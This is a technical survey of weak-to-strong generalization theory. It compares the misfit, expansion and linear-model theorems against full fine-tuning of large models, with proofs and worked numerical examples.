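# Where weak-to-strong theory's assumptions diverge from full fine-tuning of large models

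## Weak-to-strong training and what the theories assume about it

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the student, learns a task from labels that a less capable model, the teacher, has produced. Both start out pretrained, meaning they have already learned general patterns from a large body of text or other data before training on the task. Knowledge distillation, an older practice, usually uses a large teacher and a small student.

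Researchers study the method mainly as a stand-in for a problem in AI safety. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their outputs. When a model surpasses its judges, some of their judgments will be wrong, and training on them might lower the model's performance to the judges' level. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human judge. They found that students usually became more accurate than their teachers but less accurate than the same models trained on correct labels.

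That result needs an explanation, because the training objective rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that matched them perfectly would be only as accurate as its teacher. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about what keeps the student from copying the teacher, or what happens when it does. These theorems rest on simplifying assumptions, and many describe a simpler kind of training than the 2023 experiments used.

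### The pipeline, step by step

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and labeled 1 if the answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong. They balanced the two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

1. Split the labeled dataset in half, keeping examples that share a question or a premise in the same half. Train a small pretrained model on the first half with the correct labels. This model is the teacher.
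2. Run the teacher on the second half and record its predictions. Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's probabilities, so a label might be 0.7 rather than a plain yes.
3. Train a large pretrained model on the second half, using the teacher's labels in place of the correct ones. This model is the student. It made at most two passes over the data, and the researchers chose the stopping point by how well the student matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples.
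4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the student could do with good supervision.

All three models then answer the same test questions, which have correct labels. The first step splits the data so that the teacher labels examples it hasn't trained on and makes the mistakes it would make on new material. On the half it trained on, it could partly repeat the correct answers from memory.

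Other tasks needed small changes. In chess, the teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 with the single move it rated most likely. In reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the label was the teacher's probability for one of the replies. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

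### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score the outcome with a ratio that they call performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

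PGR is very sensitive to small changes in the student's accuracy when the teacher is already close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one more correct answer in every hundred moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also leaves out how well the large model performed before it was trained on weak labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) object to this omission in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, arguing that the method has worked only if the student also beats the same large model without any weak supervision. The objection is strong for any task that the large model can already do from a prompt, because a student can then have a good PGR and still have lost ability in training.

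The theorems mostly concern a different quantity, the gain, which is the teacher's error on the true task minus the student's. In the first example, the gain is 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points. The theorems often measure error by a loss, such as the average squared difference between prediction and truth, so a proven gain may not equal the gain in accuracy.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

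A neural network processes its input in layers. The layers before the last one turn the input *x* into a list of numbers called the representation, *h*(*x*). The last layer, called the output layer, combines these numbers into an answer, in the simplest case as a weighted sum, *w*·*h*(*x*) + *b*. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the language model's output layer, which scores possible next words, with one that has two outputs, one for each answer.

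Two common ways to adapt such a network to a task are linear probing and full fine-tuning. A linear probe keeps every weight inside *h* at its pretrained value and fits only *w* and *b*. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so the representation changes along with the output layer. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran some of their experiments on BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights and a representation of 768 numbers. A linear probe on BERT with one output fits 769 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million weights.

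The two methods can also produce different sets of functions. A probe can only produce functions of the form *w*·*h*(*x*) + *b* with one fixed *h*, while full fine-tuning can produce *w*·*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) + *b* for any setting of θ, the weights inside the representation. The second set contains the first, because θ can stay at its pretrained value, and it also contains the probes on every other representation the network can compute. Averaging the outputs of two probes gives another probe, whose weights are the average of theirs, but generally no single network of the same size can compute the average output of two fully fine-tuned networks. Many settings of θ may also fit the labels about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps.

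Charikar and colleagues justify the simpler setting by noting that practitioners often tune only the last linear layer. That is true, but it was not the main setting in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) note that those experiments also trained the representation, and give this as one reason their own students, with frozen representations, were less accurate on the same datasets.

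### Five assumptions

Five conditions recur in the theoretical work, or in attempts to apply it to language models.

- Convex class. The set of functions that the student can learn contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If *f* and *g* are in the set, so is λ*f* + (1 − λ)*g* for every λ between 0 and 1. Linear probes with a plain numerical output meet the condition. Probes that turn their score into a probability generally do not, because averaging two of the resulting S-shaped curves rarely gives a third curve of the same type.
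- Fixed representation. Training leaves *h* alone and changes only what comes after it.
- Realizability. Some function in the student's class equals the true target exactly. With unlimited correct labels and perfect optimization, the student would then match the target everywhere.
- Unsystematic teacher errors. The teacher's mistakes follow no pattern in the inputs that the student could learn. A teacher that flips a coin on one question in five makes errors of this kind, and with enough examples they average out. A teacher that marks every long answer as correct makes systematic errors, and more examples only make the pattern clearer.
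- I.i.d. data. The training examples come independently of one another from one fixed distribution, and the test examples come from the same distribution. A theorem can need the second half of this condition without the first, if it imagines a student that trains on the whole distribution at once.

### The families of theory

In their misfit theory, Charikar and colleagues model training as a search for the function in the student's class that is closest to the teacher's labels, measured by average squared difference. The misfit is the distance that remains when the search ends. Their Theorem 1 states that the student's error on the true task is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student is therefore guaranteed to improve on the teacher by at least the misfit, which is zero if the student can match the teacher's labels completely.

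Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend this result to classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows steeply for confident wrong answers. The set of probes with probability outputs is not convex, so their Theorem 4.3 lets the student use a weighted mixture of *k* output layers on one frozen representation, which adds an error term that shrinks like 1/√*k*. They used 100 output layers in most of their experiments. Their student also minimizes the divergence between student and teacher in the reverse of the standard direction. The guarantee therefore covers a training procedure that Burns and colleagues did not run, and it applies to the loss, not to accuracy.

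*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from the data instead. It links each input to its neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text, and assumes that inputs the teacher labels correctly are linked often enough to inputs it labels incorrectly, a property called expansion. In the paper's test case, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible". The rule mislabels "an incredible waste of time" but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time". A student that gives both phrases the same label cannot match the teacher on both, and it will tend to learn the correct label if correct labels are more common. The same reasoning applies to reviews that contain neither word, which the teacher leaves unlabeled.

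Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about plain fine-tuning. They model the pretrained student as a mixture of several linear regressions, one for each latent concept, such as a style of answering. The teacher's labels come from the right concept but are less accurate. In one of their examples, a small model told to talk like a pirate wrongly names John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Fine-tuning on such answers passes on both the style and the mistakes. Their Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the student's error when the teacher is biased, and adding more weak labels doesn't reduce it. The bound still allows some improvement over the teacher. They propose instead to put a few of the teacher's examples in the large model's prompt, have that model answer the remaining questions afresh, and train on the new answers.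 Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the error of this procedure.

A last family of theories uses linear models, whose mathematics is explicit enough to trace how a teacher's mistakes affect the student. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) assume Gaussian features, more features than training examples, and a student that fits every weak label exactly with the smallest possible weights. They also assume that the true signal stands out more strongly in the student's features than in the teacher's. As the dataset grows, the student can approach perfect accuracy even if the teacher is barely better than chance, provided that the student sees enough weak labels but not too many. With too few, the student also ends up guessing. Wu and Sahai connect this result to language models through lazy training, in which fine-tuning barely moves the weights and the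 network behaves like a linear model with one feature for each weight. Whether real fine-tuning moves the weights that little is an empirical question.

Random-feature networks are closely related to these linear models. Their first layer has random weights that stay fixed, and only the output layer is trained. A wider network counts as stronger. *Weak-to-strong generalization even in random feature networks, provably* (Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) proved a limit on how far such a student can improve. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that for certain targets the student reaches that limit, with an error that scales as the square of the teacher's. Dividing the teacher's error by ten would then divide the student's by about a hundred.

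### Which theorem needs which assumption

The table compares the main theorems with the five assumptions. "By construction" means the property holds because the student is a linear model, although the theorem does not list it as a premise. "Same distribution" means the theorem compares training and test error over one distribution but involves no random sample.

| Theorem | Convex class | Fixed representation | Realizability | Unsystematic teacher errors | I.i.d. data |
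|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Same distribution |
| Charikar and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Yes | Yes | Approximately | No | Yes |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, Corollary 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Same distribution |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, Theorem 4.3 | No, uses a mixture of *k* output layers | Yes | Yes | No | Same distribution |
| Lang and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 (inputs with teacher labels) | No | No | No | No, but limits where errors fall | Same distribution |
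| Lang and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 (inputs without teacher labels) | No | No | No | No, but limits where errors fall | No, tests on inputs left out of training |
| Somerstep and colleagues, Proposition 3.2 (plain fine-tuning) | By construction | By construction | Yes | No, assumes a systematic bias | Yes |
| Somerstep and colleagues, Theorem 4.3 (relabeling) | By construction | By construction | Yes | No, allows bias or random noise | Yes |
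| Wu and Sahai, Theorem 3.2 | By construction | Yes | Yes | No, the student can copy the teacher exactly | Yes, Gaussian |

No theorem needs all five, and none explicitly requires the teacher's errors to be unsystematic. Each relies on other conditions instead. The misfit theorem assumes both convexity and realizability, and Charikar and colleagues observe that under these two conditions, any departure from the teacher's labels moves the student toward the truth, whatever the errors look like. Lang and colleagues require the teacher to be wrong on fewer than half of the labeled inputs in each class, and they also need the neighbor links described above. Wu and Sahai cap the number of weak labels, and they expect a student trained by gradient descent to begin imitating its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features.

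The framework of Somerstep and colleagues shows most directly how the assumption would help. If the teacher's errors are independent noise, plain fine-tuning with no pull back toward the original model gets the target right on average, though it needs more data. If the errors are a bias, the student's error has a floor. Burns and colleagues describe their own teachers' mistakes as dependent on the input and much harder to deal with than uniform noise, which puts language models closer to the biased case.

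Realizability is easier to relax than the other conditions. Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues allows the best function in the student's class to miss the target by a small distance ε, which weakens the guarantee by a term of order √ε. It also allows the student to train on a finite i.i.d. sample instead of the whole distribution, which adds terms that vanish as the sample grows. The theorem still requires the student to find the function in its class that best fits the teacher's labels, whereas Burns and colleagues trained for a few passes over the data at most, and often less on the language tasks.

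The two theorems of Lang and colleagues are the only ones in the table that don't assume a fixed representation, so only they directly cover a fully fine-tuned network. They instead assume that the student is robust, meaning it gives most inputs the same answer as their neighbors, and that the data expand with respect to every function the student could learn. Expansion is hard to verify for a large network. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough in principle to estimate it, but finding the worst case is intractable, so they use a heuristic search, which they ran on linear classifiers over frozen sentence embeddings.

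## Convexity, and what happens when the student can copy its teacher

The proof of Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem uses convexity in a single step, which fails for a fully fine-tuned network. Full fine-tuning also causes another problem. A student flexible enough to learn the truth is often flexible enough to reproduce its teacher, and the guaranteed gain is then zero.

### The theorem and its proof

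Write *G* for the target, *T* for the teacher's function and *S* for the trained student's. Each turns an input *x* into a number. Let *V* be the student's class, the set of all functions it could learn. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the data:

d(*u*, *v*) = average over *x* of (*u*(*x*) − *v*(*x*))²

In this notation d(*T*, *G*) is the teacher's error, d(*S*, *G*) is the student's error and d(*S*, *T*) is the misfit. Suppose that *V* is convex, that it contains *G*, and that *S* is the member of *V* closest to *T*. Then

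d(*S*, *G*) ≤ d(*T*, *G*) − d(*S*, *T*)

The proof has four steps.

1. Treat training as a projection. *S* is the point where the shortest line from *T* meets the set, so no other function in *V* is closer to *T*.
2. Split the teacher's error. The difference *G* − *T* equals (*G* − *S*) + (*S* − *T*). Squaring and averaging gives d(*T*, *G*) = d(*S*, *G*) + d(*S*, *T*) + 2*C*, where the cross term *C* is the average of (*G* − *S*)(*S* − *T*). The theorem follows if *C* is not negative.
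3. Move a little way from the student toward the target. For a small number *t* between 0 and 1, let *M* = (1 − *t*)*S* + *tG*. This is a weighted average of two members of *V*, and *V* is convex, so *M* is also in *V*.
4. Find the sign of the cross term. By step 1, *M* can't be closer to *T* than *S* is. Expanding the square gives d(*M*, *T*) = d(*S*, *T*) + 2*tC* + *t*²d(*S*, *G*), so 2*tC* + *t*²d(*S*, *G*) ≥ 0. Divide by *t* and let *t* shrink to zero. What remains is *C* ≥ 0.

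If *C* were negative, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher's labels, so *S* would not have been the best fit.

Only step 3 uses convexity, and it would still hold if *V* merely contained the straight line from *S* to *G*. The step also uses realizability, because *G* is on that line and so must be in *V*. It depends on the frozen representation too, because averaging the weights of two output layers works only if both use the same features.

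### Worked examples

If only two inputs exist, a function is a pair of numbers, which we can draw as a point in the plane. To keep the numbers round, the table uses the total squared difference instead of the average, which only doubles every entry. The target is always (0, 0).

| Student class | Teacher | Trained student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole horizontal axis | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
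| Only (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (1.1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.21 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Only (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | (1.1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |

In the first row, the student can output anything on the first input but must output 0 on the second. It therefore copies the teacher's mistake on the first input but not the larger one on the second. The theorem holds with equality, 5 = 1 + 4, because the student's possible outputs form a complete straight line, which makes the cross term zero.

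In the second row, the class contains only the points 0 and 2. The target is 0, so realizability holds. But the teacher, at 1.1, is slightly closer to 2, so the student fits its labels best by choosing 2. If the theorem applied, the student's error would be at most 1.21 − 0.81 = 0.40. Its actual error is 4, more than three times the teacher's. The cross term is (0 − 2)(2 − 1.1) = −1.8, and twice its magnitude, 3.6, is exactly the difference between 4 and 0.40. Step 3 of the proof would move the student from 2 to, say, 1.8, which is closer to both teacher and target, but 1.8 is not in the class.

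Moving the teacher from 1.1 to 0.9 gives the third row, where the same non-convex class produces a perfect student. So without convexity, a gain is still possible but no longer guaranteed. Realizability alone still limits the student's error. Because the target is in the class, the student is at least as close to the teacher as the target is. The student's distance from the target is therefore at most twice the teacher's, and its squared error is at most four times the teacher's.

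The last row adds all the points between the two, which makes the class convex, so the theorem applies again. But the student can now copy its teacher exactly, so it gains nothing.

### Why fully fine-tuned networks don't form a convex class

A network with one hidden ReLU unit, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, shows the problem. It computes *a*·max(0, *wx* + *b*) + *c*, whose graph has one bend and is flat on one side of it. Both max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*) have this form, but their average, |*x*|/2, slopes on both sides of its bend, so no setting of the four weights produces it. A second hidden unit would fix this case, but then averages of two-unit networks can need four units. In general, averaging two networks requires running them side by side, which takes about twice the width.

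Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved a general version in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. They considered the set of functions that a feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers and units can represent when its weights may take any values. This set can be convex only if the activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, is a polynomial, and none of the common activation functions is.

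Petersen and colleagues prove by contradiction that a network class isn't convex if it contains a non-polynomial function. A function is a center of the class if the straight line from it to every other member stays inside the class. They show that a network class can't have more linearly independent centers than it has weights. In a convex class every member is a center, so the class would contain only finitely many linearly independent functions. But shifting the input of a single non-polynomial network gives infinitely many.

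The misfit proof also holds whenever the target is a center. Constant functions are always centers, because a network can move toward any constant by shrinking its output weights and adjusting its final bias. But no one needs weak-to-strong training to learn a constant, and there is no particular reason to expect a useful target to be a center.

Petersen and colleagues also show that the class isn't even nearly convex for ReLU, sigmoid and several other activations. For any fixed margin of error, some average of two networks is farther than that from every network in the class. This theorem has limited bearing on fine-tuning because it depends on being able to multiply a network's output by any number and stay in the class, so that any gap between an average and the nearest network can be scaled up without limit. Fine-tuned models have bounded outputs and weights that start from their pretrained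 values, and the theorem doesn't measure how large the gaps are in that smaller region. Under lazy training, where the network is almost linear in its weights, the reachable functions form a nearly convex set.

The theorem also doesn't cover transformers. The counting argument probably still applies, since a transformer also has finitely many weights and its outputs vary smoothly with them.

Treating training as a projection raises another technical difficulty. In a non-convex class, two functions can tie for the best fit to the teacher, as they would in the two-point example with the teacher at (1, 0). A best fit may also not exist. Petersen and colleagues show that, for all the activations they list, networks of a fixed size can get ever closer to certain functions, such as a sudden step, that no network of that size computes. Closeness here is measured by average squared difference, and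 the weights grow without limit as the fit improves.

### When the student can copy its teacher

The misfit theorem is also true but useless when *V* contains the teacher's function *T*. The member of *V* closest to *T* is then *T* itself, so an exact minimizer copies the teacher, mistakes included. The misfit and the gain are both zero, and the inequality reduces to the statement that the student is no worse than its teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju say this of their own theorems.

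Linear probes mostly avoid the problem because the teacher's answers are a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and a student restricted to weighted sums of its own, different features usually can't match them everywhere. A fully fine-tuned student is much less restricted. A large feed-forward network can typically reproduce a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, and a large language model can probably nearly reproduce a small one of similar design.

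The theorem is informative only when the student's class contains the truth but not the teacher. These conditions are hard to meet together, because making the student more flexible makes its class more likely to contain the truth but also more likely to contain the teacher.

Making the student's class convex worsens the copying problem. If we start with all networks of a fixed size, with no limit on their weights, and add every average of any number of them, the enlarged class can approximate any continuous function, by the argument that Petersen and colleagues use. That includes the teacher's function, so the misfit can be made as small as we like. For full networks with no limit on their weights, convexity therefore restores the step that the proof requires but removes the misfit that the theorem turns into a gain.

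Oliveira and Paquette give a case in which the student's class is convex and the student eventually copies its teacher completely. Their student is an infinitely wide random-feature model that starts from zero and moves toward the teacher's function as it trains. In their formula, the student's error after unlimited training equals the teacher's, so all the gains in this model come from stopping earlier.

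Burns and colleagues did observe gains under full fine-tuning. If their students could have copied their teachers, something other than the shape of the class kept them from doing so. There are three obvious candidates, and the theorem leaves out all of them:

- The student sees a finite number of weak labels. It can match every one of them and still differ from the teacher on new inputs.
- Training stops before the student reaches the best fit.
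- Many functions fit the training labels about equally well, and the optimizer tends to reach some of them rather than others.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows these causes at work in a model where the student's representation does change. Each input has three patches, like patches of an image. Two carry signals about the correct label, and the third is random noise. Some signals are easy and others hard. The teacher is a linear network that does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer and fixed output weights. With the right weights, it can classify every input correctly.

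This student can also copy its teacher exactly. Since max(0, *z*) − max(0, −*z*) = *z*, pairs of ReLU units with opposite weights can reproduce any linear function. The misfit theorem would therefore guarantee no gain here, even if the student's function class were convex. Oh and colleagues nevertheless prove large gains, for a reason that depends on the amount of data.

When data are scarce relative to the noise, the student can fit the weak labels by memorizing the noise in individual examples and still reach nearly the best possible test error, but if the dataset is below a certain size, this memorization ruins its performance on new inputs. When data are abundant, the student reaches almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the teacher's training labels. In simulations, continuing to train the student until it fit all of those labels raised its test error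 back close to the teacher's.

Both results rely on how gradient descent treats data in which signals recur across examples and noise does not. Many inputs also contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher can label these correctly from the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from them and use it on inputs where the teacher is guessing. The proofs by Oh and colleagues require a large enough share of inputs with both signals. The model shows that a student can beat a teacher it is able to copy, but it doesn't show whether language datasets have a comparable structure.

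In the theorem, misfit is what remains after the best possible fit. When a large network is trained for one or two passes over the data, the measured misfit also includes whatever the student hasn't learned yet. A student that had learned nothing would have a large misfit and a large error. So a correlation between misfit and gain among fully fine-tuned students doesn't by itself confirm the theorem.

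### A synthetic test with non-linear outputs

Charikar and colleagues checked whether their result holds without convexity. They created artificial regression tasks from a randomly initialized five-layer network, which served as the true representation. They pretrained an eight-layer representation for the student and a two-layer one for the teacher on ten of these tasks, then froze both. On each of 100 new tasks, they trained only the output layers, with 2,000 correctly labeled examples for the teacher and 2,000 weakly labeled ones for the student.

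The main version of the experiment used linear outputs. The non-convex version passed each output through a fixed curve: tanh or sigmoid, which are both S-shaped, or ReLU. The gain still tracked the misfit closely for all three, and the paper suggests that the theorem may hold in more general settings.

That is encouraging, but these classes are only mildly non-convex. None of the three curves ever decreases, so if we move the student's score (before the curve is applied) in a straight line toward the target's score, the final prediction on every input moves toward the truth or stays where it is. Such a path is nearly what step 3 of the proof needs. The best-fit condition then gives a version of the cross term that weights some inputs more than others, and the unweighted version will often have the same sign. The two-point class has no such path, and a network that has to reorganize its internal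 features along the way may not have one either.

The test also didn't examine copying, because the student had to fit 2,000 labels using a frozen representation of only 16 numbers and so couldn't memorize them.

### Averages of many output layers

Mulgund and Pabbaraju restore convexity by making the student a weighted average of the outputs of several linear probes. The set of all such averages is convex. If there are *N* possible inputs, *N* + 1 output layers, or heads, are enough to represent any of these averages. That is far too many for realistic data, so they use *k* heads in Theorem 4.3 instead.

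The proof relies on random sampling. Treat the weights in a large average as probabilities and draw *k* heads accordingly. The plain average of the drawn heads is usually close to the full average, so at least one set of *k* heads must be close. The theorem then reads

student's loss ≤ teacher's loss − misfit + an error of order 1/√*k*

Halving the error term takes four times as many heads. With *c* possible answers instead of two, the error term is of order √(*c*/*k*). The theorem also requires that the heads' probabilities not be too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

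Both losses are cross-entropy against the correct labels. The misfit is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For yes-or-no questions, with *p* and *q* the two probabilities of "yes",

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student), which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, but the theorem needs a student that minimizes the reverse, KL(student ‖ teacher). Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 and the student 0.99. KL(teacher ‖ student) is then about 1.61, and KL(student ‖ teacher) is about 0.64. The reversed loss penalizes a student much less for being confident where its teacher is unsure.

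The proof requires this order because KL divergence has its own version of the projection argument. If *S* minimizes KL(*S* ‖ *T*) over a convex class that contains the target *G*, then KL(*G* ‖ *T*) is at least KL(*G* ‖ *S*) + KL(*S* ‖ *T*). The usual order has a matching result for a single ordinary probe, because the log-odds of such probes form a convex set. But that result bounds KL(*S* ‖ *G*), which is infinite whenever the correct answer is certain and the student gives any probability to the wrong one. The bound is therefore useless when the correct labels are plain yes or no.

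Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the effect of *k* by raising it from 1 to 100. The difference between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, an image dataset whose 1,000 classes far outnumber the 100 heads. Beyond a certain point, adding heads had little effect, so the remaining difference probably has another cause. They suggest the cause is that realizability did not hold on their real datasets.

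The repair makes optimization harder. Fitting a single probe with the usual cross-entropy is a convex problem, which gradient descent can solve reliably. The reversed loss makes the problem non-convex, but the theorem still assumes that training comes very close to the best fit. The theorem also guarantees little for an ordinary student with one head, for which the error term is largest.

Their experiments kept the representation frozen, but the theorem allows other classes. In principle, one could take *k* fully fine-tuned networks, average their probabilities and train them together on the reversed loss. Convexity would then no longer be an obstacle to covering full fine-tuning, but copying still would be, because an average of many large networks can fit the teacher at least as well as one network.

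### Averaging over teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and realizability. They accept that the cross term may be negative and put a limit on its size. To do so, they treat the whole experiment as random and average over many imagined repetitions, each with new data and a newly trained teacher. For squared loss their result is

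student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(student's error) × √(distance from the student to its mean teacher)

The first three quantities are averages over the repetitions. The mean teacher is the average of all the teachers that could have led to the same student. If the student equals this average, the last term is zero and the gain is at least the misfit.

The inequality covers a fully fine-tuned network, but it may not give a useful guarantee. In the two-point example with the teacher fixed at (1.1, 0), the mean teacher is the teacher itself, and its unsquared distance from the student is 0.9. The last term is 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the bound is 1.21 − 0.81 + 3.6 = 4, which is exactly the student's error. The bound holds, but it allows the student to be much worse than its teacher, whose error is 1.21. The last term also contains the student's true error, so computing it requires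 correct labels.

Xu and colleagues prove that the term vanishes in one setting, ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) on top of a very wide, fixed random layer. This setting again has a convex class and a frozen representation. Let *B* be the part of the teacher's error that comes from random variation between teachers, and let γ be the number of weak labels divided by the number of input dimensions, with γ below 1. The misfit and the guaranteed gain both approach *B*(1 − γ). With half as many labels as dimensions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least *B*/2. As γ approaches 1, the guaranteed gain falls to zero because the student has enough labels to copy its particular teacher.

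The gain in this example comes from differences between teachers. A student that can't identify which teacher it had ends up near the average of the plausible ones, which partly cancels their individual quirks but not the mistakes they all share. In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen language models and found that students had a lower test loss when they learned from the combined predictions of several teachers. This fits the theory, but combined predictions are often more accurate than a single teacher's, which could also explain the result.

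## Realizability, and whether the gain equals the misfit

Besides convexity, the misfit theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some function in the student's class equals the target. Without realizability, the student may gain less than its misfit or end up worse than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem covers this case by adding an error term, but the term is large unless the class comes very close to the target.

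Several groups have also measured both gain and misfit. The two are nearly equal on artificial tasks. On real data they tend to rise together, but the misfit is usually larger than the gain, which could not happen if the theorem's assumptions held.

### How much a small miss costs

Let *P* be the best student, the function in the class *V* that is closest to the target *G*. As before, *T* is the teacher's function, *S* is the trained student's, and d is the average squared difference. The error term depends on three distances:

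- *D* = d(*P*, *G*), the best student's error
- *F* = d(*T*, *G*), the teacher's error
- *A* = d(*S*, *P*), the distance from the trained student to the best one

Under realizability, *P* is the same as *G* and *D* is zero. Otherwise, leaving aside terms for the finite sample, the proof gives

d(*S*, *G*) ≤ *F* − d(*S*, *T*) + 2*D* + 2√(*DF*) + 2√(*AD*)

The argument goes from *G* to *P* and back again.

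1. Apply the original theorem to *P* instead of *G*. Since *P* belongs to *V*, *A* ≤ d(*T*, *P*) − d(*S*, *T*).
2. Relate d(*T*, *P*) to the teacher's true error. The square roots of these distances obey the triangle inequality, so √d(*T*, *P*) ≤ √*F* + √*D*. Squaring gives d(*T*, *P*) ≤ *F* + *D* + 2√(*DF*).
3. Do the same for the student, which gives d(*S*, *G*) ≤ *A* + *D* + 2√(*AD*).
4. Substitute the first two results into the third.

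Suppose the best student's error is 0.01, the teacher's is 0.2, and the trained student is at a distance of 0.1 from the best one. The three extra terms are then 0.02, 0.089 and 0.063. They add up to about 0.17, nearly as much as the teacher's error, so the theorem guarantees a gain only if the misfit is above 0.17. Steps 1 and 2 limit the misfit to about 0.20 here, so the guaranteed gain is at most about 0.03.

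The extra terms are large because they contain square roots. The best student's error is 0.01, a twentieth of the teacher's, but its square root is 0.1. If *D* were a hundred times smaller, the extra terms would still come to about 0.015.

### When the misfit overstates the gain

This error term is a worst case, and it does not determine which of the two quantities will be larger. For linear probes with squared loss and no limit on their weights, we can calculate the difference exactly, because *V* is then a flat space, like a plane, and the line from any function to its closest point in *V* meets *V* at a right angle.

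Two leftover parts matter. *T* − *S* is the part of the teacher's function that the student can't fit, and *G* − *P* is the part of the target that it can't express. Because both are at right angles to *V*, the student's error is *A* + *D*, and the teacher's error is *A* plus the average squared difference between the two leftovers. Subtracting one from the other gives

gain = misfit − 2 × average over *x* of (*T*(*x*) − *S*(*x*))(*G*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))

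The misfit therefore overstates the gain if the two leftovers tend to have the same sign. This happens when the teacher has learned something about the task that the student's features can't express.

A two-input example shows how much this can matter. The student can output anything on the first input but must output 0 on the second. The target is (0, 1), which the student can't match, so its best outputs are (0, 0). The table uses total squared differences.

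| Teacher | Trained student | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The teacher in the second row is right about the second input. The student can't reproduce that answer, so all of its misfit comes from losing something the teacher got right, and it ends up worse than the teacher. In the third row, the teacher errs in the opposite direction from the student's limitation, and the gain is twice the misfit.

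Under realizability, *G* − *P* is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly. For this kind of student, the equality follows from Pythagoras's theorem, so observing it in an experiment confirms little more than that the assumptions roughly hold in that setting.

### Regression experiments

Charikar and colleagues ran three versions of their synthetic experiment with linear outputs. In the first, the student had the true representation. In the second, the student and teacher each had their own pretrained representation. In the third, the researchers made both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the true one, with less noise for the student. In all three, the gain was close to the misfit.

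The first version had to produce this result, apart from sampling error. The other two are more informative because they show that the leftover parts overlapped little, even though the student's representation was imperfect.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with KL divergence as the loss, after scaling each model's outputs to sum to one over all inputs. The true representation had 16 layers, the student's had eight and the teacher's had two. They again froze the representations. The points clustered around the same line for both directions of the divergence, although the proof for the usual direction needs an extra assumption.

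Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. Students were now worse than their teachers by about the size of their misfit, so the plots mirrored the earlier ones. This follows from the formula above. If the teacher is almost perfect, the two leftover parts are almost identical, so twice their overlap is about twice the misfit and the gain is about minus the misfit.

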